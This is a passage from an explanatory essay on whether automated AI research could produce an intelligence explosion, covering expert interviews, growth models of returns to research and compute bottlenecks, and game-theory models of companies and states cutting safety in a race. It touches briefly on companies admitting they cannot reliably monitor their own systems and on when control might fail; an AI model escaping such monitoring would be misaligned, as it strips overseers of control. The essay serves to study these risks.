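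The study has a selection problem. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. They found ten of these through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, and chose most of the others for papers or workshops on related subjects. People who think self-improving AI is a silly topic were probably less likely to spend an hour discussing it, though the team tried to include dissenters. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, so the study contains little from senior academics. One author developed the categories without a second person to check them, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to help classify the answers behind some of the charts.

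For these reasons, the figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to all AI researchers. The disagreements within the group are more informative. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles, such as AI's lack of judgement in choosing good research questions. One PhD student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise an important idea in advance, which makes it hard to train a model to do so.

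Company researchers explained the split by what they had seen. One said that colleagues remembered arguments from two and four years earlier that progress would stop, all of which "just turned out to be false". Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and some said that raising the subject could damage a career. Some participants offered a simpler explanation, which is that people who believe in rapid progress leave universities to join the companies. The companies would then be full of believers even if working there changed nobody's mind.

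Only two interviewees across both groups clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But in 16 interviews, people doubted that growth would be explosive, citing technical limits such as shortages of computing power or data.

An older and much larger survey found similar uncertainty. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 53% of respondents gave an intelligence explosion at least a 50% chance. The survey defined it as technological progress in general becoming more than ten times faster within five years because AI had automated most research and development. That is broader than an explosion in AI research, which could finish before most other technologies had sped up at all. The survey was also done before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies, so opinions may have changed a good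 deal since.

### The dissenters

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. He has long argued that language models are the wrong kind of system to reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text, which leaves out most of what a child learns by watching the world. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had read. He thinks an intelligent machine needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. He expects progress towards such machines to be gradual, with no single moment when someone switches on AGI.

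If LeCun is right, companies that automate research on language models might only get better language models. But AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so a system may not need to understand the physical world to be good at it. The GovAI paper reports that AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. Even if AGI requires a new design, a large automated workforce might find it. LeCun's argument is stronger against the later step to superintelligence, which would also require understanding people and physical objects.

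François Chollet, who created the widely used neural-network library Keras, points out in an essay that Field and colleagues cite that science already improves itself. Scientists build better instruments and computers, which help the next generation of scientists. Yet even with far more researchers and better tools, progress has not exploded, because each field gets harder as it advances. Chollet expects any kind of AI to meet the same resistance.

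Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors accept much of this. They note that fields from computer hardware to drug development have needed ever more researchers to keep up the same pace. But they answer that the research workforce would now grow much faster. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow a hundredfold. If research were fully automated, the current rate of efficiency gains could produce the same growth in months or years. The dispute is whether the workforce would grow faster than the problems get harder. Eminent scientists disagree about that, so counting how many are on each side won't settle it.

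### What insiders are in a position to know

Insiders see some things early. Pachocki saw promising results from reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so he had good evidence about the direction of AI that outsiders lacked. His current forecast may rest on similar evidence. But in 2023 he had already seen the new ability, whereas he is now predicting how a process will develop after several rounds of improvement, which nobody has observed.

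Company insiders also have a commercial interest in making their technology look powerful. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day Pachocki's essay came out, OpenAI said its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. Investors could read both the essay and the figure as evidence that OpenAI has extraordinary technology. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate.

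Still, admitting that you can't reliably monitor your own product is an odd way to advertise it, since it invites regulation and may worry customers. A subtler suspicion is that the leading companies would benefit from the regulation, because strict licensing could suit a company that already has a licence. This is a good reason to examine the policies that companies propose, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) recommends taking Anthropic's warnings seriously without using them as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

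In October 2026, Clark told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change. In *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he wrote that the world was in the early stages of the singularity. He also described himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it. He is therefore not a neutral observer, but his openness about his role helps readers judge his account.

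Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as marketing. He gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the field, and his message was bad publicity for two employers. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right about the date, because working on pretraining gives a person no special knowledge of when control might fail. He was better placed to judge whether his colleagues felt pressure to hurry. Insiders are therefore unusually good witnesses to the race, though they have written less about it than about an intelligence explosion.

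The number of people giving warnings can also mislead. Hinton, Bengio, Clark and Pachocki all signed the same paper, which relies heavily on figures from Anthropic and a few independent measurements. If those figures overstate how much AI contributes to research, all 22 authors could be wrong for the same reason.

One of the company researchers interviewed in 2025 assumed the length of tasks AI could handle would double every four months, and thought 40-hour tasks might be about five doublings away. That works out to roughly spring 2027. A year later, Hinton and his co-authors put the doubling time at about three months, so on this measure the researcher had been slightly too cautious.

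## Growth models: can automated research feed on itself?

Trends in task length help people forecast when AI could take over a company's research, but not what would happen next. Progress might speed up, hold steady or slow down, depending on whether the AI workforce grew faster than the remaining problems got harder. Growth models quantify both effects. Most of those used for AI derive from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which researchers produce new ideas and each idea makes the next one harder to find.

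Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson adapted this approach to AI in 2025. They ask whether, once AI does all of the research, better software could keep progress accelerating without new chips. "Software" here covers everything that improves AI except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools around a model.

### The arithmetic of doublings

Suppose a company's chips can run 100,000 AI researchers, and these researchers find a way to do the same work with half the computing power. Software efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can now run 200,000 researchers. The workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, without the company buying more chips or hiring more people.

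The next doubling will be harder, because the researchers have already used the easiest ideas. Eth and Davidson measure how much harder with the *returns to research*, written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the work ever done on the problem, including what people did before AI took over the research.

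If r = 1.5 and the total so far is 100 units of work, efficiency doubles when the total reaches 159, because 2^(1/1.5) is about 1.59. The first doubling therefore takes 59 more units. For efficiency to double again, the total has to grow by the same factor, to 252, which takes another 93 units. But the company now has twice as many researchers, so they finish those 93 units in the time the original workforce would have needed for 47. The second doubling takes 79% as long as the first.

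The general rule is that each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The work required grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the workforce that does it has doubled. If the first doubling takes six months, the results look like this:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.35 times | The same | 0.79 times |
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
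| Tenth doubling | 87 months | 6 months | About three weeks |
| All ten doublings | About 27 years | 60 months | 26 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In all three columns, AI improves AI in a feedback loop, but only r = 1.5 produces an explosion. At r = 1 the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and at r = 0.7 progress slows.

The formula gives impossible results if extended too far. At r = 1.5, the 33 doublings after the first ten would take less than three months in total, and software efficiency would become infinite around month 29. The formula can describe the early part of an explosion, but something else has to end it, such as a fall in r or a delay that more researchers can't shorten.

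### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing two past growth rates. If the computing power needed to reach a given test score halved three times while cumulative research effort doubled twice, r was 1.5 over that period.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites the research group Epoch AI's estimates of returns, which run from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after accounting for kinds of progress besides efficiency. The September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio and others, published by GovAI, relies on work by Ho and Whitfill, who found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates returns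 of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Epoch's range starts below 1, but the other central estimates are all above 1, which mildly supports the view that an explosion will happen. The ranges are too wide to settle much, though. If the first doubling took six months, the third would take four years at 0.4, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. With the same first doubling, ten doublings would take a total of 15 months at 3.6, the top of the range.

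These studies also don't independently confirm each other. Tadepalli took most of his efficiency data from earlier work in the same small literature, and Davidson and Eth both co-wrote the September paper. An error in the shared data could affect several of the estimates.

Such an error is quite possible, because both growth rates are hard to measure. Published estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient differ by a factor of ten, according to Tadepalli. Companies' research staff and computing power have also grown together, so their effects are hard to separate. If some past gains came from extra computing power, crediting them all to researchers will produce too high an estimate.

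### Software, chips and factories

An explosion could also involve hardware. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, each with its own delay. They also estimate how likely each is to accelerate by itself once AI has taken over the work, and how much it could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of accelerating | Room for growth |
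|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and other software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | Ten-trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and produce a new stock of chips | About 65% | A further million-fold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots, and mines the raw materials | Years to build a factory | About 80% | A further 100,000-fold on Earth |

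The hardware loops are more likely to feed on themselves because their returns look higher. Each past doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. Not all of that came from research labour, but Davidson and colleagues think the returns to labour alone are probably still above 1. In chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles how many new robots they can build, which gives returns of 1 if raw materials don't run out. Improving the robots would raise the returns further.

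The loops would also reinforce each other. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75% chance that the software and chip technology loops together would accelerate, and a 90% chance that all three loops together would. These estimates leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chances are lower.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a financial feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, research in one sector also makes research in other sectors more productive. Together, these effects can let automation overcome diminishing returns even where no single sector could do so alone.

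The software loop matters most for a race between AI companies because a company could run it on chips it already has, without new factories and with few outsiders noticing. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. An explosion that also needed better chips would involve firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed many more factories might favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser rules. Hardware could still produce an explosion after software progress had faded, but it would be slower and require far more people.

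### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the size of a software explosion. Their model has four main inputs: how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, the value of r, how far software can improve before reaching its limits, and how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

Even if r is below 1, the initial speed-up from automation could produce a burst of very fast progress. Suppose automation cuts the time for the first doubling of efficiency from six months to one. At r = 0.7, efficiency would double five times in about ten months before the slowdown became serious. Genewein and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind report, put recent progress in algorithms at threefold a year, and at that rate five doublings take just over three years. Society would have to deal with three years' worth of software progress in less than one year,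 even though the feedback loop was weakening.

According to Forethought's summary of the paper, Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" means everything AI has recently gained in a year from both more computing power and better software, though in the model software has to produce all of it alone.

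It is hard to say what such gains would mean in practice, but Davidson and Houlden quote an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a million-fold improvement might do. A company might start with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. It could end up with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would surpass a top expert by about three times as much as a top expert surpasses a median one.

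Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. Their estimate of the limits to software improvement is weaker than the rest. One of the two explained on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, that the estimate came from asking various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then having reviewers check the results. The same author agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty was much larger than the model allowed for, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely than the published figures imply.

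The September paper's best-known result, that a year of progress could eventually take a tenth of that time, or about five weeks, comes from a similar calculation. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors assume that AI does all the research, that r stays between 1.2 and 1.9, and that nothing else slows progress. Under those assumptions, the pace rises tenfold within about a year and a half.

The date depends heavily on the choice of r within that range. With a first doubling of six months, Eth and Davidson's formula gives a tenfold speed-up after about 19 months at r = 1.9, but only after about 50 months at r = 1.2. A shorter first doubling would bring both dates forward in proportion. The speed-up takes seven doublings (a gain of roughly 130-fold) at r = 1.9 but 20 (about a million-fold) at r = 1.2, so the lower r has to persist for far longer. The five-week figure is best read as a calculation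 of what full automation could do if nothing else held it back, but four things might hold it back.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers usually have to test new ideas for training models, and tests take computing power. A company whose workforce grows a thousandfold still has the same chips, so most of the new researchers might have to wait to use them.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power in research, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits how much research gets done. At zero, every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power and can produce nothing without it.

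A standard formula for combining the two inputs is

research output = [½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). The equal weights are only for illustration, and both inputs start at 1. Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, quotes Epoch AI's version of the objection. Epoch pointed out that in American manufacturing the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7, so that ρ is about −0.4. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of researchers with fixed computing power could raise output only 5.7-fold. The explosion would stop almost as soon as it started.

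The number 5.7 is very sensitive to ρ. At −0.2 the limit is 32-fold, and at −0.1 it is about a thousandfold. Most people in this debate accept that ρ is negative, according to *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process*, but they disagree about how far below zero it is. Epoch said it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

An elasticity estimated from small changes in factories may also not apply to very large increases in computing power. The formula treats both inputs alike, so with an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited computing power could make a team of fixed size at most 5.7 times as productive. That is hard to believe of a team that moves from pocket calculators to a modern data centre.

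In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the model. In the baseline version, they found that the two inputs were substitutes, which would let an explosion continue. When they accounted for how large the best models had become, the inputs were complements, which would probably prevent one.

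The results differ because the two versions treat a large research budget differently. Suppose a company's computing power grows a hundredfold, and so does the computing power needed to train the best models. The company can run a hundred times as many small experiments, but no more full-scale ones than before. The added computing power therefore helps its research a great deal if small experiments are informative, but not at all if only full-scale ones are.

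Companies already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, as the September paper notes, and automated researchers might learn to do this better. They could also plan experiments more carefully and stop the hopeless ones early. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, and nobody outside the companies knows how common that is.

A middle position is possible. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, so there is no limit to how much extra labour can speed up progress, but a thousandfold increase in labour raises the pace only about 45-fold. If r measures the returns to labour and compute combined, it has to exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate with a fixed stock of chips.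 Only the top of Ho and Whitfill's range is that high. However, more efficient training would reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would lower the threshold.

If informative experiments have to be large, limited computing power would be enough to stop an intelligence explosion. Computing power would also give governments something practical to control, since it is easier to count than ideas. Tadepalli argues, partly on these grounds, that regulation should restrict the computing power companies use for research.

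### Training runs take time

A company can't double the efficiency of its models in three weeks if it needs three months to train each one. In the example with r = 1.5, the fourth doubling takes exactly three months and every later one takes less. From then on, either each new model has to more than double efficiency or the company has to improve its models without retraining them from scratch.

Toby Ord shows in a paper for Forethought that if every generation of AI takes the same time to produce, progress can't become infinite within a finite time, however large the improvements are. A true mathematical singularity requires the time per generation to shrink toward zero.

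Growth could be explosive without a singularity. If each generation of AI took three months and was ten times as efficient as the last, a company's AI would become 10,000 times as efficient in a year. To achieve this, a few generations of AI would have to discover many improvements at once, without seeing how each one worked in a finished model. They might be able to find some of these improvements using smaller models.

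Davidson and colleagues think the delays may shrink as AI improves. Fine-tuning and other changes to a finished model take much less time than training a new one. Better training methods also let a company reach the same level of ability with a shorter run, though companies have usually used the time saved to train a bigger model instead. There is still no direct evidence on these shortcuts, so training time remains a good reason to doubt the later, faster parts of the curve, but a weaker reason to doubt that progress could become several times faster than it is now.

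### Some tasks resist automation

Eth and Davidson's model starts when AI can do all the work, so it can't show what happens while people still do part of it. Tadepalli's model covers that earlier period and treats research as a long list of tasks. AI progress improves *capability*, which lets AI do more of the tasks, and *efficiency*, which gets more work out of each chip on the tasks AI can already do.

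Simpler models merge the two, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his model, extra copies of an AI system don't help with a task that the system can't do.

The tasks left to people then limit total research output. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks with unlimited computing power, and people concentrate on the other half. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks, and his formula then limits output to about six times what people could produce alone. The limit rises to about 370 times when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and to more than 100,000 times at 99%. If research needed all its tasks in fixed proportions, these limits would be much lower, for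 instance only tenfold at 90%.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, titled his sceptical essay on recursive self-improvement *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). The question is fair, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. But code is only part of research, and in Tadepalli's model the limit stays low until AI can do most of the tasks. The lack of an explosion so far is therefore weak evidence that one will never come.

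Tadepalli shows that an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. AI never takes over every task in this model, but an explosion can happen if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

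To estimate the returns for capability, Tadepalli used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of the tasks that the best models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. In the data he used, this length had doubled every four to seven months. He combined this trend with the spread of task lengths to estimate how quickly the share of tasks left to people was shrinking. His estimate of the returns was 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

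Efficiency looks like the tighter constraint, since its figure was only 1.07 and it was the lower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. The September paper's faster trend in task length, a doubling about every three months, would raise the returns for capability but not for efficiency, so it would make an explosion only a little more likely.

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. This isn't quite the real-world probability, because the model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which would lower the odds, and holds the number of chips fixed, though companies keep buying more.

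### Ideas get harder to find

Chollet's argument that science meets more resistance as it advances applies to AI research too. Companies can remove duplicated text from their training data and correct a wasteful balance between model size and training data, but they can make each of these gains only once. After such easy gains, each further improvement takes more work.

Estimates of r already account for ideas getting harder to find. If ideas had not been getting harder to find, the historical estimates would have been far higher. With an r of 1.2, the next doubling takes 78% more work than the last, but progress still speeds up because the workforce has grown by 100%. Anyone who raises this objection to an explosion therefore has to show either that the estimates are too high or that ideas will get harder to find more quickly than in the past.

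Software efficiency has a physical limit, and r has to fall as researchers approach it. If r dropped below 1 after ten doublings, AI would already have become a thousand times as efficient. Davidson and colleagues think the limit is much further away, at a gain of about ten-trillion-fold, or 43 doublings. They assume that each thousandfold gain in effective compute improves ability about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software alone would allow about four such steps. Their estimate of the limit is largely guesswork, but it would have to be too high by a factor of billions for the limit to be only ten doublings away.

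Data could also run short. According to the September paper, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Companies have partly solved this in mathematics and programming, where models can try a problem many times and learn from the attempts that a computer marks as correct. This method works better for AI research than for fields with slow feedback, such as biology, so an explosion could be much larger in AI research than in most other fields.

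### What the models cannot settle

Every estimate of r comes from a period when people did most of the research, but the models apply those estimates to a period when AI would do the work. AI researchers might waste less effort than people, because copies can share what they learn almost at once, or more, because thousands of copies of one model may keep having the same idea. Nobody can measure the difference until AI does much more of the research.

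The models also leave out most of the decisions in the argument about a race. A company may keep people checking results, and a government may order it to slow down. Rivalry may affect how companies divide computing power between research and paying customers. Any of these could change the outcome as much as raising r from 0.7 to 1.5.

Recent measurements don't remove the uncertainty either. Cotra noted that a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. r is meant to measure whether it will compound. A single jump in speed, like the one in the example with r = 0.7, would at first look much the same as compounding acceleration.

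Better data would make it much easier to predict whether an explosion will occur. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never happened when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of the range, and it happened 85% of the time in the fastest fifth. He calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors propose budget reports that would separate spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of a gain in efficiency came from better research and how much from more chips.

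## Game theory: why rivals might cut safety

The growth models leave out the people who decide how hard to push research and how carefully to check it. Game theory studies such decisions, where each player's best choice depends on what the others do. It can show when a sensible company that fully understands the danger would still cut safety, though it can't predict how companies will behave.

### Racing to the precipice

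*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model of the race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Adding a unit of safety therefore lowers a team's score as much as losing a unit of capability.

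After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

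Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win instead, it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions than the leader, which means choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. The follower will undercut the leader if

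s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can take every precaution.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. The follower would then have nearly a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, whereas a win by the leader would be worth nothing to it. With the same gap and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

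Both teams in this model are rational and know that disaster is likely, but neither can improve its own prospects by being more careful. The model's numbers aren't forecasts, because they depend on how it measures capability. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although customers may prefer a system that reliably does what they ask. The teams choose only once, so they can't make an agreement and punish anyone who breaks it.

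### More teams and more information

When teams don't know who is ahead, the result depends on how much capabilities vary. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
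|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this example, five teams are more dangerous than two in every row, at both levels of enmity. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety slightly gains the same extra chance of winning however many rivals it has. But the added risk only hurts it if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in five with five teams and one time in two with two, so a team with more rivals expects to lose less by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, extra teams add danger by narrowing the average gap between the top two, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

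Information is dangerous because it lets teams see when the race is close. Two teams at enmity 1 both take every precaution if they are completely ignorant of capabilities. If they learn each other's capabilities, the gap is less than 1 three times out of four, and the leader then cuts safety.

Neither result always holds. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is likely to be a strong team that has no need to take risks. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. When both μ and enmity are low, full information can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability.

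### When a team that is behind will gamble

In the Armstrong model, the follower never gambles, because the leader cuts safety just enough to make gambling pointless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the weaker side more choices. In its model, two states compete over a risky technology, such as an AI weapon, and learn more about it over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

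A state that is far enough behind has no weaker version to deploy, so if it gambles, it has to deploy at the limit of its knowledge. In one of the paper's numerical examples, doing so carries an 11% risk of disaster, while holding back by one level carries a 1% risk. If the state caught up first, it could deploy something equally effective at the 1% risk. A close race can therefore be safer than one in which a state has fallen behind.

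According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this happens when the two sides are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close to the leader in capability. If the laggard has little chance of winning, or wouldn't much mind losing, it waits, and the danger increases if it catches up. Because a disaster would harm both, the leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard gambles.

Safety research can backfire in this model. In a case with low enmity, both sides hold back their most powerful versions if deploying them carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, both always deploy them. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely overall, because both sides would start deploying versions they had previously held back. Larger safety improvements do reduce the total risk.

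The model is about states and weapons, but its reasoning also applies to a company a few months behind its rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support, reporting that players who fell behind in a simple laboratory race game turned to unsafe development. The players had much less at stake than a company would.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

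People often call the AI race a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. A promise to hold back is worthless without enforcement, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would not.

In a *stag hunt*, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each wants to stay if the other stays. In an AI race of this kind, each side does best by matching the other, whether the other shows restraint or races. Mutual restraint is stable as long as both sides trust each other enough.

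Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race between states to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". The first column below uses their illustrative payoffs, and the other columns change only the reward for racing alone.

| Payoff to one side | Katzke and Futerman's example | Higher reward for racing alone | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
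| Both hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence in the other side needed to hold back | 11% | 50% | No amount is enough |

The bottom row comes from comparing expected payoffs. In the first column, a side that thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better if p is above 1/9. The reward for racing alone therefore determines how much trust is needed and whether trust can help at all.

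People disagree about which game describes AI largely because they include different things in the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the international race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so pausing always makes a country less secure. The formula leaves out the chance of a disaster because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. If governments or companies take the risk of disaster into account, the result depends on how large they think it is.

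Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show this with a model of two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading company is ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. There are three possible results:

- If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome from an even start at the edge of what is safe, provided the companies care enough about near-term profits.
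- At moderate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt.
- If the risk is high, pacing is stable, and a policy of always racing is not.

When the risk is low, both companies prefer the race because their profits grow faster and they think a disaster is unlikely, so they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. Other people might still object, but the model includes only the companies' profits. Companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down.

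The race game in the 2026 experiment has a similar pattern, though with different rules. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which used AI models as players, describes a game of this kind in which a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. A company that has made unsafe moves may lose everything at the end, while its rival keeps its winnings. If players must either always play safe or always play unsafe, the calculations in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* show that unsafe play is the only stable outcome until the risk from constant unsafe play reaches about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, either outcome is stable. The thresholds are high because a company that races alone gets about 122 points if no accident happens, compared with 59 for each company if both play safe.

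Even the risk of a large shared catastrophe may not deter companies from deploying AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) considers a race already under way. Suppose a company believes that a catastrophe is 30% likely whoever deploys AGI, and that a rival will deploy it next month if it doesn't. Waiting would leave the risk at 30% and let the rival take the prize. Because the risk is the same either way, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice, and the company deploys AGI even if it expects the result to be bad for itself.

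Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because companies expect to lose more but still deploy just as early. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. When the market is larger than a critical size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

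Tan compares this result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Players in that model decide before the race starts, when holding back can still prevent it, whereas Tan's players assume that their rival is already speeding up. "If we don't build it, they will" is therefore a factual claim that a company or government may be wrong about. Greater danger is a good reason to hold back if doing so would lead the rival to slow down, but otherwise it doesn't change the decision.

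A company also needs to know whether its rival is keeping to an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks the deal. The threat is weaker if companies can hide new models before release, because a company that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, pacing can fail if that response comes too late.

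This can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information usually makes a race more dangerous, because the information is about different things. The leader has a reason to cut safety if it learns that a rival is close behind, whereas evidence that a rival has kept its promise gives a company a reason to keep its own. Inspectors could in principle confirm that each company was respecting a limit without revealing who was ahead, though that might be hard to keep secret in practice.

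The leader could also offer to share some discoveries with its rival if the rival gives up another kind of technology, a deal that Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse in *The IAEA Solution*. Such a deal can be self-enforcing, but if the prize for winning is large, it works only when the gap between them is moderate.

### How an expected explosion raises the stakes

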